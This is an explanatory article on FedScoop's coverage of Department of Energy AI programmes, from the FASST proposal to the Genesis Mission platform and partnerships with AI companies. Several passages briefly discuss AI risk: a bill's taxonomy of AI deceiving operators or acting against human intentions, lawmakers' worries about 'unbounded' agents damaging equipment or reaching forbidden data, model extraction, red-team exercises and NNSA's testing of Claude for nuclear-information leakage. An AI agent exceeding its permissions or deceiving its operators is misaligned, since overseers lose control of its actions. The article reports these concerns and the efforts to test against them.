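# FedScoop's coverage of Department of Energy AI efforts and the Genesis Mission

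## FedScoop, the Energy Department and the FASST proposal

FedScoop is an online trade publication that covers technology in the US federal government. Since 2024 it has followed two attempts to turn the Department of Energy's (DOE) laboratories and supercomputers into a national programme of AI for science. The Biden administration proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST, in May 2024, but Congress never passed the bill that would have authorised it. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025.

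### FedScoop and its publisher

FedScoop is one of several titles published by Scoop News Group, a media company specialising in public-sector technology. When Scoop News Group (2022) launched a sister title, DefenseScoop, it cited 14 years of reporting and events in the military field. FedScoop's contact page claims more than 7.1 million "monthly unique engagements", which is not a count of readers. Its daily newsletter has more than 100,000 subscribers, according to an October 2025 job advertisement, Talking Biz News' *FedScoop seeks a tech and government reporter*. FedScoop writes for people in federal agencies, universities and the technology industry, many of whom buy technology for the government or sell it to the government.

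Its visible income comes from advertising and events. The contact page has an address for advertisers, and the company runs conferences with technology vendors where officials speak. In August 2025 Bridget Carper, a deputy chief information officer at DOE, spoke at a Salesforce summit "presented by FedScoop", according to a caption on FedScoop's *Bridget Carper* page. The job advertisement lists moderating panels as one of a reporter's duties. Vendors can therefore be both the company's business partners and subjects of its reporting, and officials can be both sources and event guests.

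FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026), written by Lindsey Wilkinson in April, came out of such an event. Carl Coe, DOE's chief of staff, spoke about the Genesis Mission's budget at AI Talks in Washington on April 14, and Wilkinson disclosed that Scoop News Group had organized the event. These events give reporters access to senior officials, but they also give the company a commercial reason to keep those officials willing to come back. Disclosure helps, but officials' conference remarks are still promotional and need to be checked.

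Wilkinson has written most of FedScoop's DOE coverage since late 2025. According to FedScoop's *Lindsey Wilkinson* page, Wilkinson also covers the Departments of Homeland Security and Transportation, and previously covered how companies use generative AI. Rebecca Heilweil wrote the 2024 story on FASST.

FedScoop's coverage of DOE extends well beyond research programmes. In *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*, a DOE spokesperson confirmed to FedScoop that the department had cut off employees' access to the chatbot. In mid-2024 FedScoop covered a 61-page guide to generative AI that DOE had distributed internally on June 14, with a note that staff could now request ChatGPT. A formal policy from the Department of Energy (2025) followed in December 2025. That year FedScoop also reported that DOE had replaced its chief information officer with a network engineer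 from SpaceX, a story that The Daily Scoop Podcast, from the same publisher, introduced with the words "FedScoop has learned". For these stories, reporters obtained facts from the department or confirmed them with it. The FASST story was different because DOE wanted the proposal to be widely known.

### The department, its laboratories and its computers

DOE traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It funds and oversees 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Argonne and Oak Ridge. The laboratories carry out much of its science and weapons work and employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. DOE also has 34 user facilities, such as particle accelerators and X-ray sources, where outside scientists can run experiments. In its AI strategy, the Department of Energy (2025) dates its involvement in AI to the 1960s, when it began sponsoring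 the underlying mathematics and computer science.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so NNSA relies on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. This is one reason DOE owns some of the fastest computers in the world.

Machines built for simulation can also train AI because both jobs break down into simple operations that thousands of processors can do at once, provided the links between the processors are fast. A simulation of an explosion or a climate divides space into millions of small cells and repeatedly recalculates each one from the state of its neighbours. Training a neural network means multiplying large tables of numbers and adjusting billions of values slightly after each pass. Simulations usually need numbers accurate to about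 16 digits, whereas AI training can use much less precise ones, so a machine designed purely for AI would use its circuitry differently. Still, Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne that can do more than a billion billion calculations a second, now serves both general science and AI research, according to the *Genesis Mission* page of ALCF, the Argonne centre that runs it.

Three AI terms recur in the coverage. A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are foundation models for language, and DOE wanted equivalents that learn from measurements and simulations. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical values set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. This lets a laboratory use the model while keeping secret data in-house.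 An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code interpreter or laboratory equipment, to carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human direction.

### What DOE proposed

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on May 7, 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said the programme would work on problems in national security and scientific discovery that companies won't or can't invest in, according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

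A few weeks later, Rick Stevens, head of computing at Argonne and one of the programme's architects, gave an advisory committee what he called a "sketch of a plan". *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service, reports that he listed 11 possible foundation models, from particle physics to the electric grid, each needing around 100 people to build and evaluate. In all, DOE would need some 2,000 more staff. The work could "completely consume" both of the exascale computers (machines of Aurora's class) that DOE's Office of Science ran, so the department would have to build more if other research was to continue. About 200,000 researchers might use the finished models every day.

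Stevens gave no cost. DOE had asked Congress for $455 million for AI projects in fiscal year 2025, 53% more than it spent in 2023. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, told Axios that the programme would arguably need tens of billions over five years.

The case for a government programme rested on the claim that industry would not do the work. Stevens said that the laboratories had asked companies, which were interested but could not afford to train their consumer models on the enormous volumes of data that DOE generates. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argued in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024) that DOE had set the direction and pace in earlier generations of computing, but that industry led AI in investment, scale and innovation, and the department would have to join an effort already under way. Both could be right, since a company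 may lead in AI and still have little reason to model fusion plasmas. But later events favour Lockwood's view of how DOE would have to work, since the Genesis Mission relies heavily on partnerships with AI and chip companies.

### The roadmap and how reporters covered it

The Department of Energy (DOE) published its FASST roadmap on July 16, 2024. In the press release, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department promised to make its scientific data usable for AI, build energy-efficient AI supercomputers and let researchers develop trustworthy foundation models. An accompanying fact sheet set out four parts: data, computing, models and applications. Lockwood, who summarised the fact sheet in a separate note, could not give a schedule because the programme had no funding.

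Heilweil covered the release the same day in FedScoop's *Energy highlights roadmap for FASST AI program*. The short article is based entirely on documents. Its quotation from Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm comes from DOE's press release, and the one from Senator Joe Manchin comes from a statement made the previous week. Heilweil listed the four parts and mentioned that Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorise the programme, but did not give a cost.

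Other outlets reported the cost. Utility Dive, a trade outlet for the power industry, gave the bill's figure of $2.4 billion a year for five years in its second sentence. It also included a comment from an outside consultant and mentioned an earlier DOE warning that careless use of AI could expose the grid to attack. Dabbs (2024) wrote in the E&E News article *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that the initiative "requires Congress to pony up millions or even billions of dollars" in an election year. DOE's press release omitted the figure, but the bill had been public since July 10. FedScoop described what DOE hoped to build but left out the main obstacle, which was getting the money from Congress.

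FedScoop's version was more accurate on two smaller points. Heilweil's four parts match those in the bill, while Utility Dive's list replaces trustworthy models and applications with two general aims. Heilweil also wrote only that the bill would "authorize" FASST, while Utility Dive wrote that an annual appropriation would authorise it, which confuses two separate steps. Congress first passes an authorisation, which permits a programme and suggests a sum. It must then pass an appropriation before the agency can spend anything. The E&E News subheading makes the same mistake by saying that the bill "would provide" the money. Had the bill passed as written, DOE would still have needed appropriations for all of the money.

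### What became of the bill and the programme

The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as Manchin and Murkowski introduced it, required at least eight AI research centres at the national laboratories, with at least $30 million a year for each, and 500 new researchers. It also required DOE to draw up a taxonomy of AI risks, including AI that helps design nuclear weapons, deceives human operators, or acts autonomously against human intentions.

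The bill's definition of a foundation model covers only models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Read strictly, this excludes a harmless model of battery chemistry, even though DOE advertised new battery materials among the benefits.

The House Science Committee approved its own DOE bill on September 25, 2024, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The Senate energy committee rewrote the Manchin-Murkowski bill before advancing it on November 19. The version of the *Department of Energy AI Act* that Manchin reported two days later omits the $2.4 billion a year and the minimum for each centre. It keeps the centres and the 500 researchers, but authorises money only for a new section on screening foreign visitors to the laboratories.

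The full Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* page is the bill's placement on the Senate calendar on November 21. The *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, marks the bill as defunct, though its summary still includes the $2.4 billion that the committee had removed.

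In September 2024 DOE published a request for information, which formally invited outsiders to comment on how the laboratories should build the programme and whom they should work with. The deadline was November 11. A month after the deadline, in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024), the department reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". Seven months after the announcement, officials were still calling FASST a "proposed" initiative. By the new deadline, the Trump administration was four weeks old and had revoked the Biden executive order that Stevens had cited as the programme's mandate. Lockwood later added to his note that Genesis had replaced FASST.

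Much of the content survived the change of name. All four parts have a counterpart in the Genesis Mission:

| Part of FASST | What the 2024 bill required | Counterpart in the Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect and curate training data, open and classified | American Science Cloud, to host and share scientific data and models |
| Computing | New energy-efficient AI hardware and supercomputers | New AI systems, including Solstice and Equinox at Argonne |
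| Models | Foundation models for science and security within three years | Transformational AI Models Consortium |
| Applications | Models adapted to particular problems | A list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |

Some of the people are the same too. Stevens now leads the models consortium, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, found that the mission's first awards seemed to mix new projects with older plans, since DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024. This suggests that the design came as much from the laboratories as from either White House. AI agents are the clearest addition. The 2024 bill mentions automated "self-driving labs" but not agents, while the Genesis order calls for agents that test hypotheses and run research workflows. As Zhang pointed out, the order committed no money, a weakness it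 shared with the FASST roadmap.

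## The executive order checked against testimony, interviews and a demonstration

Executive Order 14363, which launched the Genesis Mission, gave DOE a list of tasks and a date for each. Readers can check what officials later told Congress and FedScoop against those tasks and dates.

### What the order requires

The White House's executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Energy Secretary responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE and says he may appoint a senior official to run it day to day. The President's assistant for science and technology, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, for the day-to-day role. Gil had joined the government in September 2025 after more than two decades at IBM.

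DOE must build and run the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system with six kinds of resource: supercomputers and secure cloud computing; AI frameworks, including agents; tools for prediction, simulation and design; foundation models for particular sciences; secure access to datasets; and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The deadlines run from November 24, 2025:

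| Deadline | Date | DOE's task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify available computing, storage and networking |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Identify initial data and models, and plan how to bring in outside datasets securely |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
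| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability for at least one challenge |
| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Report to the President on the platform's status, users and results |

The 270-day task gives DOE a lot of leeway. The department need only "seek to demonstrate" an "initial operating capability" for one challenge, subject to available appropriations. The order does not define "initial operating capability", but the phrase is common in military procurement, where it means that a first group of users has a system and can operate it.

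FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* (2025), the launch article from November, covers both leaders and all six components. It leaves out the 20 challenges, the initial capability that DOE had nine months to demonstrate, and every other deadline, placing DOE's tasks only "in the months ahead". The article also gives the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Institutes of Health "key roles", though the order names none of them. It adds context missing from the order by mentioning the administration's cuts to university research, which Kratsios's predecessor, Arati Prabhakar, had called an "assault" on research and development.

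### The December hearing

Gil testified before the House Science Committee on December 10, 2025, with all 17 laboratory directors in the audience. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* quotes him describing workflows that DOE already had. In these workflows, a scientist poses a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer, waits for the results, analyses them and triggers an experiment, whose results feed the next round. This account is Gil's, and the article does not identify a laboratory or a result.

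The article is more useful on what DOE had not decided. Gil could not yet say which models would power the platform, which companies would help develop them or how the department would work with allied countries. NIST's role was also undecided, although the launch article two weeks earlier had described it as key.

Lawmakers asked about the dangers of "unbounded" agents and of adversaries reverse-engineering the mission's models. Unless its permissions are limited, an agent that can book a supercomputer and start an experiment can also waste the machine's time, damage equipment or reach data its user isn't allowed to see. Someone with access to a model can send it large numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, or try to extract sensitive material from its training data.

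Gil promised "a tremendous amount" of protection but said success depended on the country's ability to "execute and run faster". FedScoop quotes no specific safeguard against either danger. Gil did say that some models would be classified and handled like sensitive data, while others would be open-weight. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so DOE would have to keep secrets out of the model's training data.

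The order mainly addresses who gets access. It requires DOE to vet users, control access to data and meet federal cybersecurity standards, but it sets no limit on what an agent may do without human approval. The failed 2024 bill would at least have required DOE to catalogue the risk of AI acting against human intentions.

### The February interview and the March plan

By February 2026 the mission had 26 challenges, six more than the order's minimum. Gil told FedScoop that DOE would unveil a minimum viable product that year, an early version with just enough features for people to try. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that the order required a demonstration "by mid-year". The order actually required only an attempt at a demonstration, by August 21.

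IFP, a science policy think tank, doubted that 26 challenges were an achievement. It noted that the Manhattan Project, which the order compares the mission to, had one goal. According to its analysis, most of the challenges came from existing laboratory projects, and DOE had not settled whether the platform was mainly for those challenges or for scientists in general. IFP urged DOE to choose, because the two uses call for different designs. A team cleaning up nuclear waste needs data and expertise from a few sites, while a general service has to connect all the laboratories.

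Gil also told FedScoop that every part of the work had a "red-team, blue-team element". One team uses AI to attack the system, another uses AI to defend it, and the developers fix what the attackers find. He had seen this in demonstrations the previous Thursday, but the article gives no sign that the reporter had. Such exercises are good for finding ways outsiders could break in. They address the lawmakers' worry about agents only if the teams also test what an authorised agent does when its instructions are vague or its tools fail, and Gil did not discuss this.

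FedScoop reported that a cybersecurity strategy for the platform's datasets was expected by the end of March. The executive order requires something narrower, a plan for bringing in data from other agencies, universities and companies "with appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures", which was due on March 24. Three days later, a slide in the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026) showed that an expert group "is devising cybersecurity and user vetting plan". At least part of the security work was therefore unfinished after the deadline.

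DOE does not appear to have announced a finished plan since, though the order does not require it to publish one. Its portal for funded teams, *Getting Started for Genesis Mission Performers*, has guidance on using models, coding assistants and agents safely. (The portal calls AI "Super Intelligence", the department's new name for it.) DOE also invited research proposals on cybersecurity for AI-driven science, which suggests it does not consider the problem solved.

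In July, Conner Prochaska, DOE's chief AI officer, gave a more general assurance in FedScoop's *Energy Department’s CIO office is here to ‘feed’ the Genesis Mission team* (2026). He said the department had had rules for decades and "those don't bend" for the sake of speed. But rules that old predate AI agents, so following them does not settle how much freedom an agent should have.

### How the platform should work

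Outside researchers use the platform through the American Science Cloud, which connects computers, data and instruments that stay at the laboratories rather than in one big data centre. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* says that it "federates rather than centralizes". A university team might use it to look for an alloy that can survive inside a fusion reactor.

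The team's members first log in through single sign-on, using their own university accounts. The university verifies their identity for the platform, so they don't need a separate account at each laboratory. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told FedScoop that this had been an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

The team next uses the Model Access Gateway, a single entry point to AI models, including those of outside companies. The team picks a model and generates a key, a long password that its software sends with each request. The gateway forwards each request and counts the usage against the project's allowance. The team does not have to negotiate a contract with each AI company.

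A language model can propose an alloy but cannot by itself calculate how the metal behaves under neutron bombardment, so the team uses a simulation agent to prepare the calculation, send it to a supercomputer, read the output and decide what to try next. The agent can also draw on laboratory datasets. A catalogue lists where each dataset is and how to access it, and the calculation can run near the data to avoid the slow transfer of large datasets.

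Finally, the team can add its own tools, such as a program that reads X-ray images of cracked metal, and connect them through open protocols. DOE's tools use the model context protocol, a standard way of describing to a model what a tool does and how to call it. Once the X-ray program is connected, other teams' agents could use it too.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, sets much more ambitious design targets. The system is meant to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) every minute, run hundreds of agents on long tasks and work on both classified and open networks.

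### The demonstration

DOE showed the platform on July 22, 2026, at a summit it ran in a Washington hotel. Wilkinson attended for FedScoop and reported in *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which played after "several delays and false starts". Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, announced "a platform with a capital ‘P’ here today". Some in the audience felt slightly let down. Others were impressed, including Jens Dilling, director of the Jefferson laboratory. Dilling had never seen the platform before, although his staff had built components of it.

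July 22 was day 240, so DOE was 30 days early. If the order only required an attempt, the video probably satisfies it. The video is much weaker evidence of an initial operating capability. A recording can show real software, but editing can remove failures, waiting time and human help, and the audience can't ask for a different task. Wilkinson's account also doesn't identify a challenge that the platform worked on in the video, although the order specifies at least one. It doesn't mention a physical experiment either, although automated experiments are one of the six components.

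Better evidence comes from *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a set of slides for particle physicists that listed what was "currently available" on May 18, two months earlier. Software could submit jobs remotely to supercomputing centres at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley, and the model gateway worked, but only staff of DOE laboratories could log in. So important parts of the system shown in the video were already running.

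Outside researchers would have to wait for access to the platform. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), issued on the day of the summit, said that the 278 newly chosen research teams "will gain access" to it. FedScoop also used the future tense. *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), from the trade outlet GovCIO Media, reported that the first round of funding "provides access" to 342 organisations, which made it sound as if they could already use the platform.

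### Evidence of use since July

DOE's instructions to users show that in autumn 2026 the platform was open only to teams with Phase I awards, the smaller of two kinds, and only after DOE had approved them for the gateway. According to the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, a team leader must complete a planning questionnaire, wait for confirmation of an "exploratory project" and then wait again for instructions. The video's promise, "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working," describes only the last step. Phase I projects run for nine months, so a slow start uses up a good part of a team's time.

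The same page lists "agentic workflows, data discovery, and model evaluations" as "planned but not yet active". An approved team could chat with models, build basic agents and connect its own software, but the gateway did not yet have the features agents would need to run a whole investigation. The American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, describes the gateway as providing all three planned features. The more detailed page is more likely to be right, since it tells users what to expect when they log in.

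Scientists inside the laboratories, who had access first, may still be using the platform more heavily. GovCIO Media reports that Savannah River is applying AI to turning nuclear waste into glass and Oak Ridge is applying it to designing fusion plants, but does not say that either project runs on the platform. On the available evidence, DOE had an initial operating capability in the military sense by the autumn, because a first group had the system and could use it. The evidence does not show that DOE had one for a particular challenge by August 21.

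DOE's report to the President, due by November 24, 2026, should settle much of this. The order requires the report to cover the platform's operational status, its users and any "measurable scientific advances", but does not require DOE to make it public.

### Was doubling productivity a new goal?

Wilkinson (2026) looked back at the executive order the day before its anniversary in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The article is based on an interview in which Gil pleaded for more money. It states that the mission's goals grew during its first year to include doubling American research productivity and a set of quantum aims.

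Wilkinson's sentence gets the timing of the productivity goal wrong. DOE announced the goal on the day of the launch, when its *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) promised to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Zhang quoted that promise in December 2025. Wilkinson's sentence links to FedScoop's February interview, where Gil repeated the goal, which may be why the goal came to look like a later addition.

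The order contains no such target. It lists accelerating discovery, enhancing "workforce productivity" and multiplying the return on public investment in research as aims, but gives no numbers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), also from launch day, says only that the administration intends to "dramatically expand" the productivity of federal research within a decade. Wilkinson was therefore right that the goal goes beyond the order, though DOE added it within hours.

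The more serious problem is that nobody has specified what is supposed to double. DOE's release refers to American science and engineering, while the White House refers to federal research. FedScoop's July article on the chief information officer refers to the productivity of the country's "research-and-development budget". American science includes company laboratories that DOE does not run, so doubling its output would be a far larger task than doubling what the government gets for its own spending. Doubling either in ten years would require growth of about 7% a year, from a baseline that DOE would first have to measure.

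Zhang reported that Gil proposed at the December hearing to judge the mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These are sensible measures of a platform, but all of them could rise sharply without any increase in discoveries, so they cannot show whether research productivity has doubled. Some of the individual challenges are easier to check. IFP pointed out that the nuclear energy challenge, for example, aims to halve the time needed to deliver reactors and to cut operating costs by more than 50%.

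### The quantum addition

The other half of Wilkinson's sentence is more accurate. Quantum technology was in the mission from the start. The order lists it among the priority fields, and DOE promised in its launch release to connect quantum systems to the platform. Gil told the House committee in December that AI and quantum computing were "foundational elements of new supercomputing platforms", according to Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy’s top research priorities*. Wilkinson had made the same point in June, writing that quantum had "always been part of the trio" of Genesis technologies.

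President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology on June 22, 2026, and DOE launched Quantum Genesis the next day in response to a requirement in one of them, MeriTalk reported. The launch gave quantum computing a new target, a fault-tolerant computer useful for science by 2028. Quantum computers store information in delicate physical states that heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb. A fault-tolerant machine spreads each piece of information over many components and corrects errors faster than they build up, so it can finish long calculations.

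FedScoop's *Energy Department launches Quantum Genesis initiative following Trump orders* (2026) gave deadlines for DOE's tasks, which the November 2025 launch article had not. The department had to identify technical specifications by September. By the end of the year, it and the White House budget office had to explore partnerships with companies to learn what the quantum machines would cost and how long they would take. *Energy competition aims to 'maximize' US chances in quantum race* (Bracken, 2026) reported on September 17 that the next step was a $215 million initiative to demonstrate first-generation machines, with a testbed to verify that they work.

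## Announced agreements with AI companies and new supercomputers

On December 10, 2025, Gil told the House committee that he could not yet say which companies would help develop the platform's models. Eight days later, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. Some signatories already had models running in the national laboratories, and at least one had no active work with DOE.

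### What a memorandum commits each side to

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement that two parties intend to work together. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, with "potential follow-on agreements" once specific projects take shape. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and signed a memorandum in 2026, wrote that it would "explore contributions" with DOE. As described, neither memorandum requires the company to deliver anything by a given date or DOE to buy anything.

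A contract requires the supplier to deliver something specific and the buyer to pay for it, and either can usually sue if the other fails. Deployment is a separate step, since staff can use a model only after someone has installed it or given them accounts. A result is harder still to establish, because a laboratory would have to compare, for example, how long an analysis takes and how many errors it contains with and without the model.

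The main agreements had reached very different points:

| Agreement | Furthest stage on record | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Los Alamos | Model running on a classified supercomputer | August 2025 |
| Anthropic and Lawrence Livermore | Chatbot available to the whole staff | July 2025 |
| Japan | Joint working groups formed | June 2026 |
| Scale AI | Memorandum, then consortium membership | July 2026 |
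| Reflection AI | Agreement to supply models, with no public frontier model yet | May 2026 |
| Radical AI | Memorandum, with no active DOE project | December 2025 |

### The 24 partners

Wilkinson covered the December 18 announcement in FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. The partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Wilkinson wrote that the Department of Energy (DOE) had "forged partnerships" with 24 technology companies. This is stronger than DOE's own wording in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), which calls them organisations "interested in collaborating". One of the 24, XPRIZE, is a nonprofit that runs prize competitions, not a technology company.

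The article is most useful for distinguishing the partners that were already working with DOE from those that were not. DOE's release says that signatories either had answered a request for information or had active projects, but it puts them all in one list. Wilkinson gave examples of each. AWS was developing AI tools with Idaho National Laboratory, and OpenAI was working across the laboratory system. Radical AI, a New York company, had no active project with the department. Its laboratory uses AI and robots to propose hypotheses, run experiments and feed the data into the next round.

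Joseph Krause, Radical AI's chief executive, told Wilkinson that the company "went back and forth" with DOE to tailor its memorandum to this expertise, so the memorandums were not all identical. But Wilkinson quoted none of their terms, and the article's claims about future benefits come from DOE and the companies.

DOE requires anything produced for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one maker's hardware. This condition matters to the chipmakers on the list, which include AMD, Nvidia, Intel and Cerebras.

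Signing an agreement did not guarantee that DOE would use a company's product. Elon Musk's xAI was among the 24 signatories, but in July 2026 DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told Wilkinson that the department would probably not add xAI's Grok to its staff AI tools because few employees had asked for it (FedScoop, *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*). Zimmer was talking about the department's own tools, so a laboratory could still choose to work with xAI.

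### OpenAI: from announcement to a classified machine

OpenAI's best-documented deployment at DOE predates the memorandum. On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it had agreed to install o1, or another o-series model, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos with Microsoft's help. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers at the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model.

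Most of the uses OpenAI listed were civilian: basic science, treatments for disease, energy, and protection of the power grid. The company also agreed to support work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in this area and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would conduct the review or which uses would fail it.

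Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the machine was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. NNSA (2025) published a nearly identical release that refers more generally to "o-series" models.

The move narrowed the model's uses. Los Alamos now listed them as studies of how plutonium ages (part of NNSA's work on old warheads), safeguards against biological threats and other national security research. The laboratory said it had always planned to put Venado on a secure network, but OpenAI had not mentioned this in its January announcement. Scientists without security clearances cannot use a classified machine, so much of the civilian work on OpenAI's list would have to be done elsewhere.

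The use of OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer is still the strongest evidence that any of the AI company agreements had a practical result. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that combine a general processor with an AI accelerator, and it ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers at the time. Because o3 runs on the laboratory's own hardware, researchers can use it on secret data without sending that data to OpenAI.

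It is unclear how much o3 has helped. Los Alamos wrote that the national laboratories used OpenAI models for "hundreds of applications", but gave no measurements. It also credited Venado with breakthroughs in materials, disease treatment and the electric grid. Those date from the machine's first year, before the laboratory announced that o3 was running, so they are not evidence that the model helped.

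The December memorandum added to this work and named fusion as one possible new area. FedScoop's article quoted an OpenAI spokesperson predicting "faster progress", but did not mention Venado or what an earlier agreement had produced there.

### Anthropic: from nuclear testing to a partnership

Anthropic's work with NNSA began in April 2024, when NNSA specialists started testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet to obtain dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. AI companies have difficulty running such tests alone because judging whether an answer would help someone build a weapon can require classified knowledge.

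The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* reported that nearly 1,000 people at nine laboratories spent a day in February 2025 testing AI models on problems from their own fields. (OpenAI later put the number at more than 1,000.) They had OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out that week. Anthropic expected the scientists to try using the models to plan experiments, search the literature, write code and analyse results. OpenAI, whose own models were among those being tested, organised the event. The Hill did not report how well the models did.

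In July, FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* (2025) reported that Lawrence Livermore would open Claude for Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to its entire staff after a pilot. Up to 10,000 people would have access, though the number who actually used Claude could be much lower. Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence among the research areas that would benefit, while FedScoop mentioned climate science and supercomputing.

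In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic were building a tool to detect when an AI model is giving out nuclear weapons knowledge that someone could misuse, according to *NNSA teams up with AI company* (Salem, 2025) in the Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication. Anthropic calls the tool a nuclear risk classifier, meaning a program that sorts its input as dangerous or harmless.

By comparison, the partnership announced in December 2025 was vague. Anthropic called it "multi-year" and named energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity as its three areas, but wrote only that it "seeks to provide" DOE researchers with Claude and a team of engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. It described the next stage as "potential future arrangements". The most concrete items in the announcement, the classifier and the Livermore rollout, predated it.

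### Did the 2026 dispute change DOE's use of Claude?

At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The order followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of the company's technology, but did not say what would happen to the nuclear risk tool.

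DOE was still using Claude in July. Zimmer told Wilkinson that "everybody wants it" and that the department had been "grandfathered in" because it bought Claude in 2024. Wilkinson reported that a preliminary injunction had paused the phase-out, which would otherwise have ended in August. Such injunctions last only while a case is in progress, so the phase-out could still resume. Wilkinson also found in DOE's inventory of AI uses that the Idaho, Livermore and Pacific Northwest laboratories were piloting Claude for coding, and that the department was using it to draft documents and search for information.

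Wilkinson reported that the dispute had prompted DOE to offer more models, so that losing one company would do less damage. DOE's internal suite of AI tools, Joulix, already included Google's Gemini, and Zimmer's team was adding OpenAI.

Anthropic may also have lost its place in the Genesis Mission because of the dispute. An undated list of partners on a Department of Energy page includes all of the 24 December signatories except Anthropic. The list also includes Scale AI, which signed in 2026, so DOE must have compiled or updated it after the December announcement. DOE gives no reason for the omission on the page, but the dispute is the obvious explanation. If that is right, DOE kept the Claude services it already had while the larger partnership stalled.

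### The consortium

DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026 to organise its growing list of partners. Wilkinson's FedScoop report that month, *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*, described the consortium as a single point of access to members and their resources. Its working groups cover AI models, data, computing and robotics.

Members sign a memorandum to join. According to Department of Energy (DOE) slides from May, they also "intend to contribute" computing power, AI tokens, technical expertise or other support. By July, DOE was calling these contributions "committed" and had given them a dollar value.

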